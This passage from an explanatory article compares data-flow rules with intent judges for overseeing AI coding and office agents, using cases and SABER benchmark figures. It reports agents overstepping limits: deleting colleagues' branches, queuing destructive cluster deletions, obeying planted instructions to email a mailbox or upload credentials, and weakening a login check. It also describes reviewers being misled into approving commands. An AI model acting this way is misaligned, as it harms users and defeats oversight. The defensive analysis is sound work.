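Deletion is the best documented of these. In Anthropic's published version of the remote-branch deletion mentioned earlier, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

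Anthropic now uses the case as an example of what auto mode should block, because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. In a later case, auto mode stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

SABER gives a rough idea of how much harm falls outside data rules. Only 170 of its 682 tasks are in the categories for leaked information and outbound network traffic. The other 512 involve things like tampering with code, destroying files and gaining extra privileges, which a coding agent can do without leaking anything. These proportions reflect what the designers chose to test, not how often each harm occurs.

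Defenders of outbound control can reply that its integrity rules apply to actions as well as data. The trusted-action rule can block a deletion as well as an email. If the "payments" agent tried to delete a branch because of an instruction in a stranger's bug report, the call would fail.

This reply covers only part of the problem. Of the 512 SABER tasks, 198 involve instructions that somebody planted in files, settings or tool results. The trusted-action rule could help with those, provided the company had labelled the material as untrusted. In the other 314, the agent makes a mistake or the user asks for something dangerous. No outsider influences the action, so the rule allows it. For example, it would have allowed the agent to delete the branches, assuming the company trusted its own repository.

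Limits on authority cover some of the remaining cases. For example, the "payments" gateway would block a command to delete a colleague's branch no matter who asked for it. Backups also help, but not all harm can be undone. Wu and colleagues tested a system that let the agent reverse its own changes after running a command. On SABER, that system left harm in 21.2% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all, partly because nobody could recall a credential once the agent had sent it.

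Bad advice and subtly broken code are harder for any rule on outbound data to catch, because the agent delivers them to the right people, through the right channel and with permission.

### Six actions under both methods

The table applies both methods to six actions, three by the office assistant and three by the payments agent. The flow rules are a list of approved destinations plus the trusted-action and reader rules. The judge works like auto mode, so it reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the emails or files. Its verdicts are predictions from its design, and a real judge would sometimes make mistakes.

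| Action | Flow rules | Intent judge |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys the hidden instruction and emails the mailbox's contents to the stranger | Refuse: the stranger may not read most of the emails, and an outsider influenced the call | Probably refuse: the user asked for nothing like this |
| At the user's request, the assistant sends the manager a summary that includes Ben's private email | Refuse: the manager is not a permitted reader of Ben's email | Probably allow: the user asked for it |
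| The assistant misreads Ana's email and tells the manager that the project is on schedule | Allow: the manager may read the email, and no outsider influenced it | Probably allow: the message fits the request, and the judge can't compare it with Ana's email |
| The developer pastes in a stranger's setup instructions, and the agent uploads cloud credentials to an outside address | Refuse: the address is not on the list | Should refuse, but the request appears to come from the user |
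| Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent deletes colleagues' branches | Allow under the label rules, though the gateway's limit on branches would refuse | Probably refuse: the request was vague and the deletion is hard to reverse |
| The agent pushes a bug fix to its own branch that also weakens a login check | Allow: the destination is correct | Allow: auto mode does not review edits inside the project, and normally permits pushes to the working branch |

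The credentials upload shows how the two methods are converging. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" to auto mode. These are actions the judge should never approve, even at the user's request, and they include sending code or secrets outside. The judge also now checks whether a push would go to a public or a private repository. Both measures are in effect rules about where data can go, but a model still has to recognise when an action falls under them. A proxy can refuse an unrecognised address without having to identify the data as a credential.

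The methods disagree most clearly about Ben's email, which should go to a release checker because neither verdict is entirely right. The flow rules would withhold the launch date, while the judge would release it but might also release the news of Ben's surgery.

Two of the six actions get past both methods. A judge that read Ana's email might notice that the summary contradicted it, but reading emails would also expose the judge to any instructions hidden in them. The company would have to rely on tests and code review to catch the weakened login check.

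### Using both

Outbound control and judging intent work best when outbound control comes first. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent can work freely inside a sandbox, and only requests to do something outside it go to the reviewer. OpenAI stresses that turning on auto-review only changes who answers these requests, and does not widen the sandbox or enable network access.

This leaves the judge with far fewer decisions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative picture of OpenAI's internal use:

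| What happened | Out of 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed the action without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a judge that reviewed all 10,000 actions would wrongly block about 40, while one that reviewed only 720 would wrongly block about three. The rate might well be higher on the difficult cases that reach the boundary, but with fewer actions to review, the company could use a slower, more careful judge.

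The fixed boundary also limits what the agent can do when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose an overeager agent keeps trying to upload a file, and the judge has a 17% chance of wrongly allowing each attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. A firewall that blocks the first attempt will block the third for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

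Under this order, nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, so the 9,280 unreviewed actions could include deleting the user's work. Caper's approach would cover that gap, but it also depends on outbound control. Running a command to find out what it does is safe only if the command can't send anything out, so Caper cuts off the network first. Any blocked connection is then evidence for the judge. In one test, a script that was supposed to check software dependencies read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers. Caper's report showed both, and the judge refused the command.

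Judges are also needed where a flow rule isn't enough to decide whether data should go out. This happens with exceptions, like the release of Ben's launch date, and with approved channels, such as the agent's own branch, where the destination is always correct and only the content can be wrong. In both cases the judge answers a much narrower question than whether the agent means well. For instance, it could compare a code change with the report of the bug it is meant to fix, and flag a change to the login check that the report doesn't explain.

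For the "payments" agent, the company could combine the methods like this:

1. The proxy and the gateway refuse every unapproved destination and every branch except the agent's own. No judge can overrule them.
2. Software runs each risky command in a copy of the workspace with no network, and a judge compares the effects with the developer's request.
3. The gateway scans each push for credentials and customer records. A second judge compares the change with the bug report, and can hold the push or refer it to a person but can't release restricted data.
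4. A developer approves the final merge and anything that a backup could not undo.

Commands that need the network, such as package downloads, are hard to fit into the second step. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing downloads from approved package sources, because anything downloaded stays inside the container and is deleted if the judge refuses the command. This works for downloads, but if a command changes an outside system, the judge has to decide before it runs, with less information.

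The fourth step should produce few requests. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A company can check for this decline among its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they should refuse.
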